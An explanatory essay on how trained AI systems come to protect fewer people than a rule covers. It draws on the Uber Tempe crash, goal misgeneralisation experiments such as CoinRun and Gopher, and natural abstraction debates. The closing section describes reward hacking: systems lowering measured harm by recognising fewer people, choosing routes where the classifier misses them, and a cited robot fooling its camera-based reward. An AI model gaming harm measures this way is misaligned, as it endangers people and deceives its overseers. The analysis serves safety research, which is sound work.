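# How trained AI systems can narrow the categories that rules tell them to protect

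## What a rule protects and what a trained system recognises

Many rules for automated systems protect a category of people. A driving system must not hit pedestrians, and a lending model must not disadvantage applicants because of their race. Such a rule protects only the people the system recognises as members of the category. Trained systems learn their categories from examples or scores, often without a programmer's definition, and a learned category can leave out some of the people the rule covers. Both AI safety research on systems that pursue unintended goals and the statistical study of discrimination are relevant to this problem.

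### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet to the north. Uber's experimental software was driving the car, a modified Volvo SUV, at about 45 mph, with a human operator in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency.

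The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. The software classified each object it detected as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other", then predicted the object's path. The timeline below comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

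| Seconds before impact | Class given to Herzberg | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar, a laser range-finder) | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between static and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
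| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane next to the car |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's own lane, fully in its way |

The system never labelled her a "pedestrian". By 1.2 seconds before impact, avoiding her would have required braking harder than the software's limit of 0.71 g. Uber's engineers had also built in a one-second pause before any emergency braking, and had programmed the car not to brake hard if doing so would only make a collision less severe. When the pause ended, the car sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit her at 39 mph.

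The software did not predict Herzberg's path for two reasons. First, it based its predictions on goals attached to each class of object. A vehicle in a lane, for instance, had the goal of travelling along it, but a pedestrian away from a crosswalk had no explicit goal. The software could still predict that such a pedestrian would cross, but only from observed movement and only while it continuously classified the person as a pedestrian. Second, whenever an object's class changed, the software discarded the record of where the object had been. Herzberg's class kept changing, so the software repeatedly discarded the movement history it needed to predict that she would cross.

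News coverage before the final report made a stronger claim than the report supports. McCausland (2019), in *Uber self-driving car in fatal crash did not recognize that pedestrians jaywalk*, quoted an NTSB document as saying that the car could not classify an object as a pedestrian unless that object was near a crosswalk, and IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* repeated the point. In the final report, NTSB states that the software "could detect and identify pedestrians" but would not give them a goal of jaywalking, and its account of path prediction assumes that a person away from a crosswalk could be classified as a pedestrian. The agency's explanations of why Herzberg never was are not easy to reconcile. In one passage it attributes the failure to the missing crosswalk and a design that did not account for jaywalkers, and in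 another it notes that identifying objects is hard for any automated driving system.

The restriction was designed rather than learned. NTSB attributes both the missing goal and the discarded history to the system's design, and Uber changed both after the crash. The revised software could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing mid-block, and it kept an object's past locations when the object's classification changed. In Uber's own simulation, the new version classified the pedestrian correctly at 88 metres and began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the simulated version also contained other changes, so the result cannot isolate the effect of either repair. The crash shows how harmful a gap between a rule and a system's categories can be, but it is not evidence that training produces such gaps.

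The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause, not the software's categories. She had been distracted by a television show streaming on her phone. The agency estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and weak supervision by the state. The software's limits were relevant to a separate finding, that Uber had not adequately managed a risk it should have anticipated. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. The company also trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers, using motorised dummies on a closed course, so people inside Uber knew about the pedestrians to whom the software assigned no goal.

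### A definition and its members

A definition states a condition, and the category's members are the things that meet it. Different conditions can have the same members. In a town where everybody crosses at crosswalks, "person on foot in the road" and "person on a crosswalk" differ in meaning but pick out the same people. They pick out different people on Mill Avenue. Near the crash site, on a stretch of about 500 feet that had no sidewalk, the city of Tempe counted 66 pedestrians in one day in June 2018, though a musical event nearby probably raised the number. The referent of a word or an internal concept is what it picks out in the world, so the referent of a category is the set of its actual members.

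A system may therefore state a definition perfectly but act on a different set. Let C be the protected category, meaning the people, things or systems that must not be harmed or disadvantaged under the rule. Let W be the working category, meaning the cases that the system actually treats as protected. In the Tempe case, Arizona law defines C by requiring drivers to take due care to avoid colliding with "any pedestrian on any roadway". The NTSB concluded that Herzberg's crossing violated other provisions of state law, but the phrase "any pedestrian" does not exclude a person who crosses in the wrong place.

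W is harder to identify, because the label a system gives something does not always indicate how the system will treat it. Uber's car would have tried to avoid even an unknown object standing directly in its path, but for most of the approach it did not predict that Herzberg would walk into that path. The working category that mattered was the set of people whose crossing the car planned for, and a list of the software's labels would not have revealed it.

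Two kinds of error follow. A miss is a case in C but not in W, a real member whom the system does not protect. A false inclusion is a case in W but not in C, such as a shadow for which the car brakes. Recall measures the share of real members that the system recognises:

recall = |C ∩ W| ÷ |C|

where the vertical bars mean "the number of cases in" and C ∩ W is the set of cases that belong to both.

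Suppose that 1,000 people on foot enter the road during a test, 960 of them at crosswalks and 40 elsewhere. The system recognises 950 of the people at crosswalks and 10 of the others, and it also misclassifies 60 signs and shadows as people. Its overall recall is 960 ÷ 1,000, or 96%, but its recall for people away from crosswalks is 10 ÷ 40, or 25%. W contains 1,020 cases, more than C, yet 40 real people are outside it. Narrowing means that real members of C fall outside W, whatever the size of W. A high overall recall can hide that most of the people missed are of one kind. Calculating recall also requires a count of C from a source other than the system, because the system cannot list the people it missed.

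Reducing misses usually increases false inclusions, and engineers are under pressure to limit both. Uber introduced its one-second pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car perform extreme manoeuvres. After removing the pause, the company told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased, though by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

W can also drift, meaning it changes while the rule stays the same, because of further training or changes in the world around the system.

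Isaac Asimov's novel *Robots and Empire* (1985) gives an early fictional example of the problem. The robots of the planet Solaria obey a law against injuring human beings but count only people with a Solarian accent as human. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Laws of Robotics* notes that many of Asimov's plots depend on quibbles over terms such as "human".

### From purpose to decision

A rule changes form several times before it affects what an AI system does. Someone puts a purpose into writing, engineers convert the text into labels or a reward, training turns these into a learned concept, and the system applies that concept when it acts. Each of these steps can leave out some members of the category the rule is meant to protect.

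A road-safety rule is meant to keep people on foot from getting hurt. Its text covers the cases its writers had in mind, and "pedestrian" leaves doubt about a person in a wheelchair, a road worker on his knees or a woman pushing a bicycle. This text is one part of the specification, which is everything people use to tell a system what they want: written rules, rewards, labels and limits on behaviour. A constraint limits what the system may do while it pursues its objective, as "do not hit pedestrians" does for a car whose objective is to reach an address.

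Developers cannot train a system directly on a rule's purpose, so they use labels or rewards. Training automatically adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs on many examples are close to the desired ones. People often supply the desired outputs by labelling the examples. If hurried annotators label every person with a bicycle as "bicycle", the model will learn to repeat their mistake. In reinforcement learning, the system tries actions, and a program scores each attempt with a number called the reward. Training then makes the actions that earned higher rewards more likely. If the reward deducts points only for collisions with detected pedestrians, there is no penalty for hitting undetected ones.

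A system trained on correct labels can still learn the wrong concept. Training favours whatever pattern predicts the labels, so if every person in the examples is standing on painted stripes, the system may learn to rely on the stripes instead of the person. The error stays hidden until there is a distribution shift, a difference between the cases the system was trained on and those it handles in use. A move to a new city or a change from day to night can be enough to reveal it.

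The last stage is the decision. The system may recognise a member of the protected category but protect her badly, because it requires too much certainty before acting or because another part of the software delays the response, as Uber's pause did. A language model, which is trained on text to produce text, may also reason about whether the rule applies at all.

Losses at successive stages multiply. If 95% of C's members are correctly labelled, the learned concept captures 95% of those, and the decision stage acts on 95% of what remains, the system protects about 86% of C (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95). Later stages rarely recover a member lost at an earlier one, though a separate system with its own category may. The Volvo in Tempe came with automatic braking that could detect pedestrians, but Uber had switched it off during self-driving, partly because its radar and Uber's were likely to interfere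 with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variants of Herzberg's movement, assuming that the sensors worked ideally. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

### Whether the specification was at fault

Researchers distinguish two ways a trained system can do well by some standard and still go wrong. In specification gaming, the system scores well on the specification as written but defeats its purpose. In goal misgeneralisation, the system competently pursues a wrong goal that matched the right one in training. In *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) distinguish goal misgeneralisation from specification gaming because it can occur even when the designers rewarded the right thing.

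In their example, a simulated agent earns reward for visiting coloured spheres in the correct order. During training, it can earn this reward by following a red "expert" that always takes the correct route. When the researchers replaced the expert with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that one too and received negative reward.

Checking how the specification scores the system's bad behaviour distinguishes the two failures. If the behaviour scores well, the specification was at fault. The agent that followed the wrong guide received a negative reward, which shows that the specification was right but the agent had learned something else from it.

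Two self-driving cars trained to avoid pedestrians could hit the same person for different reasons. Suppose the first is penalised only for hitting pedestrians it has detected, and training pushes it towards detecting fewer. Its designers need a different penalty. The second is penalised for hitting anyone, but it has trained only in towns where people keep to the crosswalks, so it has learned to look for people there. Its penalty is already correct, so it needs training on streets where people also cross elsewhere.

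Real cases can be harder to classify. Labels are part of the specification, so bad labels make the specification faulty even when the written rule is faultless, and a diagnosis should name the stage at which the error entered. Tempe fits neither term. The system's design was deficient, but no training process had exploited the deficiency, and the software had not learned a wrong goal from correct instructions. Defining goal misgeneralisation also does not establish how common it is. Shah and colleagues presented examples and invited further work on how likely the failure is in practice.

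### Where narrowing comes from

Narrowing in a trained system has three main causes, which arise at different stages. A system can learn a category that is too narrow because it fits the training examples as well as the correct one does. Experiments on mislearned goals have deliberately produced this type of failure. Optimisation, the search for whatever scores best, can reward a smaller category when recognising a member brings a penalty or restriction that overlooking it would avoid. And a language model that has learned the rule, and could correctly list the members of the protected category if asked, can still generate an argument that a particular case falls outside it.

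Measurement is another cause. Anti-discrimination law defines protected classes, such as race, sex or age, and an auditor checking whether a lender treats a class fairly needs to know who belongs to it. If the lender has no record of its applicants' race, the auditor estimates it from proxies, which are measurable features used in place of the one that matters, such as surnames and addresses. Some Black applicants will have names and addresses that the method associates with white people. The auditor counts these applicants as white, so if the lender unfairly rejected them, their rejections go into the figures for white applicants.

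## How training can teach a different category from the one specified

A system trained on correctly labeled examples can still learn the wrong category, because a finite set of examples always leaves some cases undecided. Two categories that agree on every training example get the same score, so the training data alone cannot determine which one the system learns.

### Why examples leave a category open

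Suppose engineers train a delivery robot to recognise people so that it can follow the rule "do not hit people". They correctly label 10,000 street images, half of which show a person. By chance, every person in the images is an upright adult. The labels fit both "human being" and "upright adult", so a model that had learned either category would make no errors for training to correct.

The robot then starts work in a district where it meets 1,000 people: 850 upright adults, 100 small children, 30 wheelchair users and 20 people who are kneeling or have fallen. If it has learned the category "human being", it recognises everyone, but if it has learned "upright adult", it misses 150 people, so its recall is 85% overall and zero for the last three groups. Testing the model on spare images from the original collection would not have exposed the difference, because those images also show only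 upright adults.

More varied data reduces the number of alternatives but does not eliminate them. Adding upright children rules out "upright adult" but leaves "upright person". To see how many alternatives remain, suppose that ten yes-or-no features describe every possible case, which gives 2^10 = 1,024 kinds of case. A category places each kind either inside or outside, so there are 2^1024 possible categories. Labels for 100 kinds leave 924 undecided, and 2^924 categories fit every label. In general, with N kinds of case and labels for n of them,

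number of categories that fit = 2^(N − n)

so each new label only halves the number. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Magical Categories*, made a similar count for black-and-white images 256 pixels on a side. There are 2^65536 such images, and the number of possible categories is 2 raised to that power.

These counts exaggerate the practical danger, because nearly all of the 2^924 categories are arbitrary lists that no ordinary learning method would produce. Every learning method has an inductive bias, a tendency to learn some patterns rather than others when the data allow several. The danger comes from the few alternatives that are at least as easy for a method to learn as the intended category. "Upright adult" could be one, since upright adults look more alike than people in general do.

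*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) includes a general lemma: if training is ambiguous between the intended goal and a substantially different one, it can produce an agent that pursues the different goal in new situations. The lemma does not give a probability for this outcome.

### The coin at the end of the level

Experiments can show which alternative a particular system has learned. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues reported what they describe as the first empirical demonstrations of the failure. Their best-known experiment used CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. A program generated the levels, so the agent could not succeed by memorising a route, but in training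 the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. In training, getting the coin and moving right had earned the same reward, and the agent had learned to move right.

The trained agent still responded to the coin to some extent. The team calculated how often an agent that could not see the coin would miss it, allowing for the times it would run into the coin by accident. The trained agent missed it less often. When the researchers placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the failure became much rarer, and larger shares reduced it further.

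How much variety a system needs in training depends on the task. In a maze game, the same team always put the reward, a piece of cheese, in the upper right corner during training, and the agent learned to go to that corner. They then trained agents with the cheese placed randomly within a region around the corner. The agents still used location as a guide unless that region was quite large, even though the corner no longer predicted the cheese's exact position.

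An experiment in a different maze shows the effect of inductive bias. The researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. Nothing in training indicated whether colour or shape mattered. The agent went for the yellow gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those in which it had to pass through the red line to reach the gem. If its designers had cared about shape, the agent could not have learned that from the reward, even though the reward was correct.

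Langosco and colleagues also found that two parts of the CoinRun agent had learned different things. The actor chooses the agent's moves. The critic estimates how much reward lies ahead, and its estimates guide the actor's training. The critic gave high estimates at the end of a level whether or not a coin was there. To test whether the actor had learned to move right or to reach the end wall, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and each time went through it and kept moving right, even though the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. Someone who had inspected only the critic would have predicted that the agent would stop there. A system that estimates harm in one component and chooses actions in another could likewise learn a different category of person in each.

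### Wrong lessons from adequate data

An agent can learn the wrong goal even when its training data contains enough information to distinguish it from the right one. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), which also covers the agent that followed the wrong guide, describes a small grid world with apples, monsters and shields. The agent gained a point for each apple and lost one whenever a monster hit it. Shields earned no points, but each one destroyed the next monster to collide with the agent. The best strategy was to collect shields while monsters were around and apples once they had gone.

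The researchers trained one agent on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present, and tested it on episodes of 200 steps. In the test, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters had gone. Training had rewarded it for apples and never for shields, so the data did distinguish the two goals, but an agent that overvalued shields lost little reward in 25 steps. An agent trained on episodes of 100 steps, long enough to include periods without monsters, behaved almost identically to one trained on the full 200.

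The same paper reports a case in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). The prompt contained ten worked examples of arithmetic with unknown quantities, each with two questions about missing values followed by the answer. Gopher handled new problems with one or three unknowns correctly. When the problem was to evaluate 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it produced the question "What's 6?", although the prompt included an instruction to give the answer once all the values were known. The ten examples fitted "ask for what is missing" and "always ask something before answering" equally well. Gopher was not retrained, so a few unrepresentative examples in a prompt can be enough to teach the wrong lesson.

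These results come from small game-playing agents and a language model years older than current ones. The coin experiment is still a standard illustration, though, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses it to explain how a model can draw an incorrect general lesson from its training data. The written record mentions children, wheelchair users and people lying in the road many times, so a model trained on a large part of it is less likely to make the delivery robot's crude error. The remaining risk is in cases that are rare in the data or contribute little to the score.

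### When the telling cases are rare

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) formally defines this as a "proxy-distinguishing distribution shift", in which situations that separate the true goal from a proxy are rare in training and more common in deployment. The paper's constant C appears below as c because C already stands for the protected category.

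| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ | A level: one particular situation, such as a maze layout or a street |
| π | A policy: the agent's rule for choosing actions |
| R | The true goal, as a reward function |
| R̃ | The proxy goal, another reward function |
| V(π, θ, R) | The total reward policy π can expect in level θ under goal R, with later rewards counting for less |
| Best(R, θ) | The policies with the highest V in level θ under goal R |
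| Best_c(R, θ) | The policies whose V is within c of that highest value |
| c | A number, zero or more, that sets how large a loss on the true goal counts |
| Λ_train, Λ_deploy | The probabilities of meeting each level in training and in deployment |
| α, β | The share of levels that separate the goals, in training and in deployment |

A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal:

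Best(R̃, θ) ⊆ Best(R, θ)

It is c-distinguishing if at least one policy that is best for the proxy falls more than c short on the true goal:

Best(R̃, θ) ⊄ Best_c(R, θ)

The shift is the list ⟨α, β, c, Λ_train, Λ_deploy⟩, with 0 ≤ α < β ≤ 1. Levels are c-distinguishing with probability α in training and β in deployment. In both cases, all other levels are non-distinguishing.

For the delivery robot, let the goal R be "deliver without hitting any person" and the proxy R̃ be "deliver without hitting any upright adult". A street with only upright adults is non-distinguishing, because the same policies work best for both goals. A street with a toddler on it is distinguishing, because a policy can do perfectly on the proxy and still hit the toddler. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call such levels "possibly" distinguishing, since another policy that does equally well on the proxy might take a route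 that misses the child.

The paper then proves that ordinary training can allow a policy that pursues the wrong goal if α is small enough. The proof assumes that rewards are scaled so that the total in any level lies between 0 and 1, and that training finds some policy whose average reward is within ε of the best possible. If α ≤ ε, at least one such policy pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment and falls more than β × c short of the best possible result on the true goal. This is because a policy that follows the proxy everywhere loses nothing on the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each of the others, so its average loss in training is at most α.

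Suppose that 1% of streets in training and 30% of streets in deployment contain someone other than an upright adult, that ε is 0.02, and that c is 0.5. The robot's average loss in training is then at most 0.01, which is below ε, so training isn't guaranteed to correct the robot. Its average loss in deployment is more than 0.15.

Like the lemma about ambiguous goals, the theorem shows that a bad outcome is possible. It does not model inductive bias, and the improvement in CoinRun when 2% of coins were placed randomly shows that a small share of cases that distinguish between possible goals can be enough. The definition also assumes that the reward is reliable in the rare levels, but this may not be true if annotators mislabel the kinds of people they seldom see. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also test a training method designed to find the rare levels.

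### Whether a capable learner would find "human" unaided

A system that learns about the world from enough data might form the category "human" without precise labels, because the category is useful for prediction. Researchers disagree about how much this would help.

Yudkowsky wrote *Magical Categories* in reply to Bill Hibbard. In 2001 Hibbard had proposed training simple machines to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, then building the result into the values of more intelligent machines. Yudkowsky had objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard had answered that a superintelligence would recognise expressions better than people do and would not make so crude a mistake.

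In the essay, Yudkowsky accepts that a capable system could easily tell a molecular smiley from a smiling person. But telling them apart does not determine whether both belong in the category. If the training data consist of a few smiles labeled positive and some frowns, cats, cars and boats labeled negative, they fit both a category that includes molecular smileys and one that excludes them. People exclude them because of what they want the category for, and the images do not contain that information.

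Yudkowsky's second example directly concerns the boundary of a protected category. Terri Schiavo was an American woman with severe brain damage whose life support became the subject of a long legal dispute. He argues that pictures of living and dead people from Ancient Greece could not teach a system whether ending her life support was murder. Nobody was on life support then, so the considerations that divide people over her case would not have affected how anyone labeled the pictures.

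John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, is more optimistic about learned concepts. Wentworth (2021), in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, divides his hypothesis into three claims:

- For most physical systems, a short summary holds everything about the system that matters far away from it.
- These summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language.
- Many kinds of learning system arrive at approximately the same summaries.

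A gear contains a huge number of moving atoms, but its angle of rotation is enough to predict what the rest of the gearbox will do. Any system that predicts how gearboxes behave would benefit from representing that angle. If "human" is a summary of this kind, systems with very different designs should learn it, and engineers would mainly have to find the concept inside the system. Wentworth presented the hypothesis as an empirical claim and wrote in 2021 that even the tools to test it did not yet exist.

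A reader commenting on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* objects that some concepts can be useful without being the only useful ones. Competing schools in science often describe the same phenomenon with different concepts. Alignment becomes much easier only if people and machines arrive at the same concepts.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025) formalise part of the question in *Natural Latents*. They consider two ideal reasoners that make identical predictions about an environment but may explain it with different internal concepts. They prove conditions under which one reasoner's concepts are guaranteed to translate into the other's, and show that the guarantee still holds if there are small errors in meeting those conditions. The theorem does not establish whether a particular trained network's concept of "human" meets these conditions. Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*,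 wrote formal proofs of several of Wentworth's earlier results and criticised both the research programme's progress and its relevance to alignment.

The two positions conflict more over a category's borderline cases than over its ordinary members. Toddlers and adults share many traits that help predict what they will do, so a system that models streets well would probably group them together, as Wentworth's hypothesis implies. But people who agree on every medical fact still disagree about whether a rule against killing covers a patient in Schiavo's condition, so better prediction does not settle that question. CoinRun is weak evidence for either position. The coin was always by the wall in training, so a separate concept of a coin would not have helped the agent predict anything.

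### Connecting the rule's word to a concept

Even if a system has a suitable concept of a human being, its designers still have to connect the rule to that concept. *The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) explains why this is hard. People care about things that they infer rather than observe, which statisticians call latent variables. A camera, for example, records light, and the presence of a person has to be inferred from it. People also want these things to go well in fact, not only to seem to, and some of the things they care about may not exist. If someone valued the happiness of ghosts, an AI trying to help would have to decide what that wish refers to in a world without ghosts.

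Wentworth gives an example in which this gap leaves people unprotected. An AI shows someone pictures from several possible worlds and asks her to rank the worlds. One world contains a genocide that most of the pictures don't show. She ranks that world low only when a picture shows a mass grave, so the AI may learn that she objects to news of mass killing and that unreported killing is acceptable. Her concept of a victim was correct, but her rankings reflected only what she could see in the pictures.

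A system that learns from people's behaviour also has to work out which concepts they were using. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a pedestrian who stands in a bike lane without realising what it is. An observer who assumes she knows it is a bike lane might conclude that she wants a bicycle to hit her. The paper studies inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program watches someone act and infers the rewards that would explain their behaviour. Standard versions assume that the person plans with an accurate picture of the situation.

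Rane and colleagues calculate how much that assumption can cost. They compare a program that accounts for the person's simplified picture with one that does not, and show that the difference in their performance on the true task is at most

γ × r ÷ (1 − γ)² × d

where γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on future rewards, r is the size of the largest reward, and d is the greatest mismatch between what an action really leads to and what the person thinks it leads to. The factor γ ÷ (1 − γ)² is 90 when γ is 0.9 and 9,900 when γ is 0.99, so a small misunderstanding can matter a great deal in long-range planning. The formula gives an upper limit, and the actual loss may be smaller.

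The team then simulated walkers that could take shortcuts through blocks on a grid. Some walkers did not know about the shortcuts, and on two of three grids this stopped them from reaching the goal they preferred. The standard program inferred with high confidence that they preferred the other goal. A second program, which inferred both a walker's preferences and its understanding of the grid, identified the preferred goal correctly. The judgements of 100 people who watched the same kind of routes resembled the second program's inferences.

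The same mistake could remove people from a protected category. For example, a driving system might learn from human drivers, some of whom pass too close to cyclists because they do not notice them. If the system assumes that these drivers saw the cyclists, it may infer that drivers do not mind endangering cyclists and act as if the rule does not protect them.

### Having the right category and using it

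A system can represent a category accurately and still base its decisions on a different one. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, draws this distinction in his objection to the word "misgeneralization". He describes two AIs that both seem, during training, to be trying to make people happy. One pursues a faulty concept of happiness that happened to match the human one in every training situation. The other has a mixture of goals, none of them happiness, whose combined effect happened to look right.

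Soares considers the word "misgeneralisation" misleading for both cases, and especially for the mixture. Evolution selected primates for passing on their genes, and some of their descendants invented condoms. No concept of genetic fitness had been guiding those descendants, so they had not applied one too broadly. Langosco and colleagues use the same history to illustrate how proxies arise, noting that people care more about food and love than about maximising their number of descendants. The disagreement is over what the word implies about a system's internal workings. Shah and colleagues avoid that implication by defining the failure through behaviour, without requiring a model to represent any goal internally.

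Soares worries that people who treat the two failures as one will expect greater intelligence to fix both. A sufficiently capable AI would probably work out what people mean by "happiness", but that understanding might not influence what it pursues. Similarly, a language model could correctly explain that a sleeping child is a person and still fail to protect her when doing so conflicts with its task.

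Steven Byrnes hypothesizes about how human brains connect a category to motivation in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025). He proposes that the brainstem has built-in cues for other people, such as faces and voices, which train a more flexible detector. The detector learns only while those cues are present, but it still responds to thoughts at other times. This would explain how someone can feel compassion for imaginary aliens that have no faces and communicate by gurgling.

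Byrnes thinks a similar pause in learning could stop a future AI from unlearning its concern for others in situations where it gains by ignoring them. But the AI would then have to extend its old concerns to circumstances it had never trained on. He describes this as a choice between two dangers and does not claim to have a solution. His argument is about an AI design that nobody has built yet, and he reports no experiment.

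### When the system's model of the world changes

A category can also stop referring to anything after training has succeeded, if the system replaces the model of the world in which its designers defined the category. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis, where "ontology" means the states and objects that a model contains. In his example, an agent must keep a region of space at a certain temperature, and it understands temperature as the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as distinct objects, in which case the old definition of its goal refers to nothing in the model.

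De Blanc works through a much simpler case. An agent believes it is in a corridor with four places, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. It then discovers that the corridor has five places, so it needs to translate its goal into the new model.

His method searches for a translation between the two models that lets each most accurately predict the other's predictions about the agent's movements and observations. The best of ten runs matched the places as follows, with probabilities for uncertain matches.

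| Place in the new, five-place model | Match in the old, four-place model |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 (0.503) or 3 (0.496) |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

The goal stays the same after the change. The old right-hand end had a value of 1 and every other place had a value of 0, so in the new model place 5 has a value of 1 and the rest have 0. De Blanc acknowledges that the method is ad hoc and the computation becomes impractical for large models. The corridor is also an easy case because the agent can see the ends.

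A goal attached to the middle of the corridor would fare worse. Suppose the agent's rule had been to protect anyone standing in the old place 3. Under the same translation, someone in the new place 4 keeps full protection, but someone in the new place 3 matches the old category with a probability of only 0.496. If the agent protected only people whose probability was above one half, it would leave the person in the new place 3 unprotected, even though neither that person nor the wording of the rule had changed.

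## How optimisation rewards a narrower category

Training merely failed to correct the CoinRun agent's mistake, but optimisation can also reward a mistake. Developers have to measure the harm a system causes in order to limit it, and the measurement often depends on the system recognising whom it has harmed. The system can then stay within the limit by doing less harm or by recognising fewer of the people it harms.

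### True harm and measured harm

Suppose the delivery robot keeps a log of injuries. The log counts one only if the robot's classifier, the component that sorts what the sensors detect, labelled the thing it hit as a person. A collision with an unrecognised person goes down as damage to property. Let h(x) be the expected harm to a member x of the protected category C, and let W be the working category. Then

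true harm = Σ h(x), over every x in C

measured harm = Σ h(x), over every x in C ∩ W

True harm exceeds measured harm by the harm to members outside W, which the log does not record. If every member runs the same risk, measured harm equals recall multiplied by true harm.

As an illustration, take 100 members who each have a 10% chance of harm, and a limit of 8 expected measured harms.

| What the robot does | Members recognised | Measured harm | True harm | Within the limit? |
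|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 90 | 9 | 10 | No |
| Recognises fewer people | 80 | 8 | 10 | Yes |
| Does less harm to those it recognises | 90 | 8 | 9 | Yes |
| Recognises fewer people and takes less care around the rest | 80 | 8 | 12 | Yes |

In the third row, the robot cuts the risk to each recognised member from 10% to about 8.9%, while the other ten members still face 10%. In the last row, the risk to the 20 unrecognised members has doubled.

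The rows differ in how many deliveries the robot makes. Suppose that preventing one injury means driving slowly enough to lose 50 deliveries a day. Passing by doing less harm then loses 50 deliveries a day, while passing by recognising fewer people loses none. Taking less care around unrecognised people may even gain some deliveries, because the robot no longer slows down for them. If developers score the robot on deliveries and require only that measured harm stays at or below 8, the safest of the three passing options scores lowest.

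Leaving a member x out of the category lowers measured harm by h(x), so measured harm falls most when the system leaves out the people at greatest risk. Leaving out ten members who each face a 20% risk lowers the measure by 2, twice as much as leaving out ten who each face a 10% risk.

The incentive to omit cases also depends on the form of the rule. A fixed limit on measured harm stops rewarding omissions once the system is within it, but a penalty for every measured harm keeps rewarding them. If the rule limits average harm per recognised case, a system can also lower the average by wrongly including cases that it never harms, much as averaging can satisfy a fairness limit.

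### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives this remark as the source of Goodhart's law. For example, logged injuries may track real injuries well until someone starts choosing robots by their logs. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions universities that rejected their most qualified applicants to look more selective and rise in the rankings.

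Manheim and Garrabrant identified four mechanisms behind the law, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises:

- Regressional: the proxy matches the goal imperfectly, so picking the best scores partly picks errors. Among many robots, those with the fewest logged injuries will include some with unusually poor recall.
- Extremal: the relationship between proxy and goal changes at extremes. A classifier that works at walking pace may fail at the speeds a robot reaches when it is maximising deliveries.
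- Causal: the proxy goes along with the goal but does not produce it, so changing one may leave the other alone. Fewer entries in a log do not heal anyone.
- Adversarial: an agent games the proxy.

Only adversarial gaming requires an agent that works against the measure. The other three can narrow a category even if no part of the system represents the measure.

### Where the pressure acts

Optimisation can narrow the category most directly through joint training, in which one process adjusts both how the robot drives and how it recognises people. The robot is then like the car penalised only for hitting pedestrians it has detected. Engineers can prevent this by training the classifier separately and then keeping it fixed, but the pressure to narrow the category can still act elsewhere.

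A system can narrow the protected category by choosing cases in which its classifier recognises fewer people. Suppose a robot can take either of two routes, each of which exposes 100 people to a 10% risk. The classifier recognises 90 of them on the first route but only 80 on the second, where the lighting is poor. Because only recognised people count towards the harm limit, only the second route falls within it, and training favours that route. The robot doesn't need to influence the classifier, as long as it can choose where it goes. Developers can produce the same result if they train twenty versions and release the one with the least logged harm, because this favours versions that overlook people.

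A system can also change the classifier's output by changing only its input, for example by approaching people from an angle at which the classifier tends to miss them. Skalse and colleagues cite a 2017 case in which a robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead placed itself between the object and the camera, and a learned model mistakenly rewarded it.

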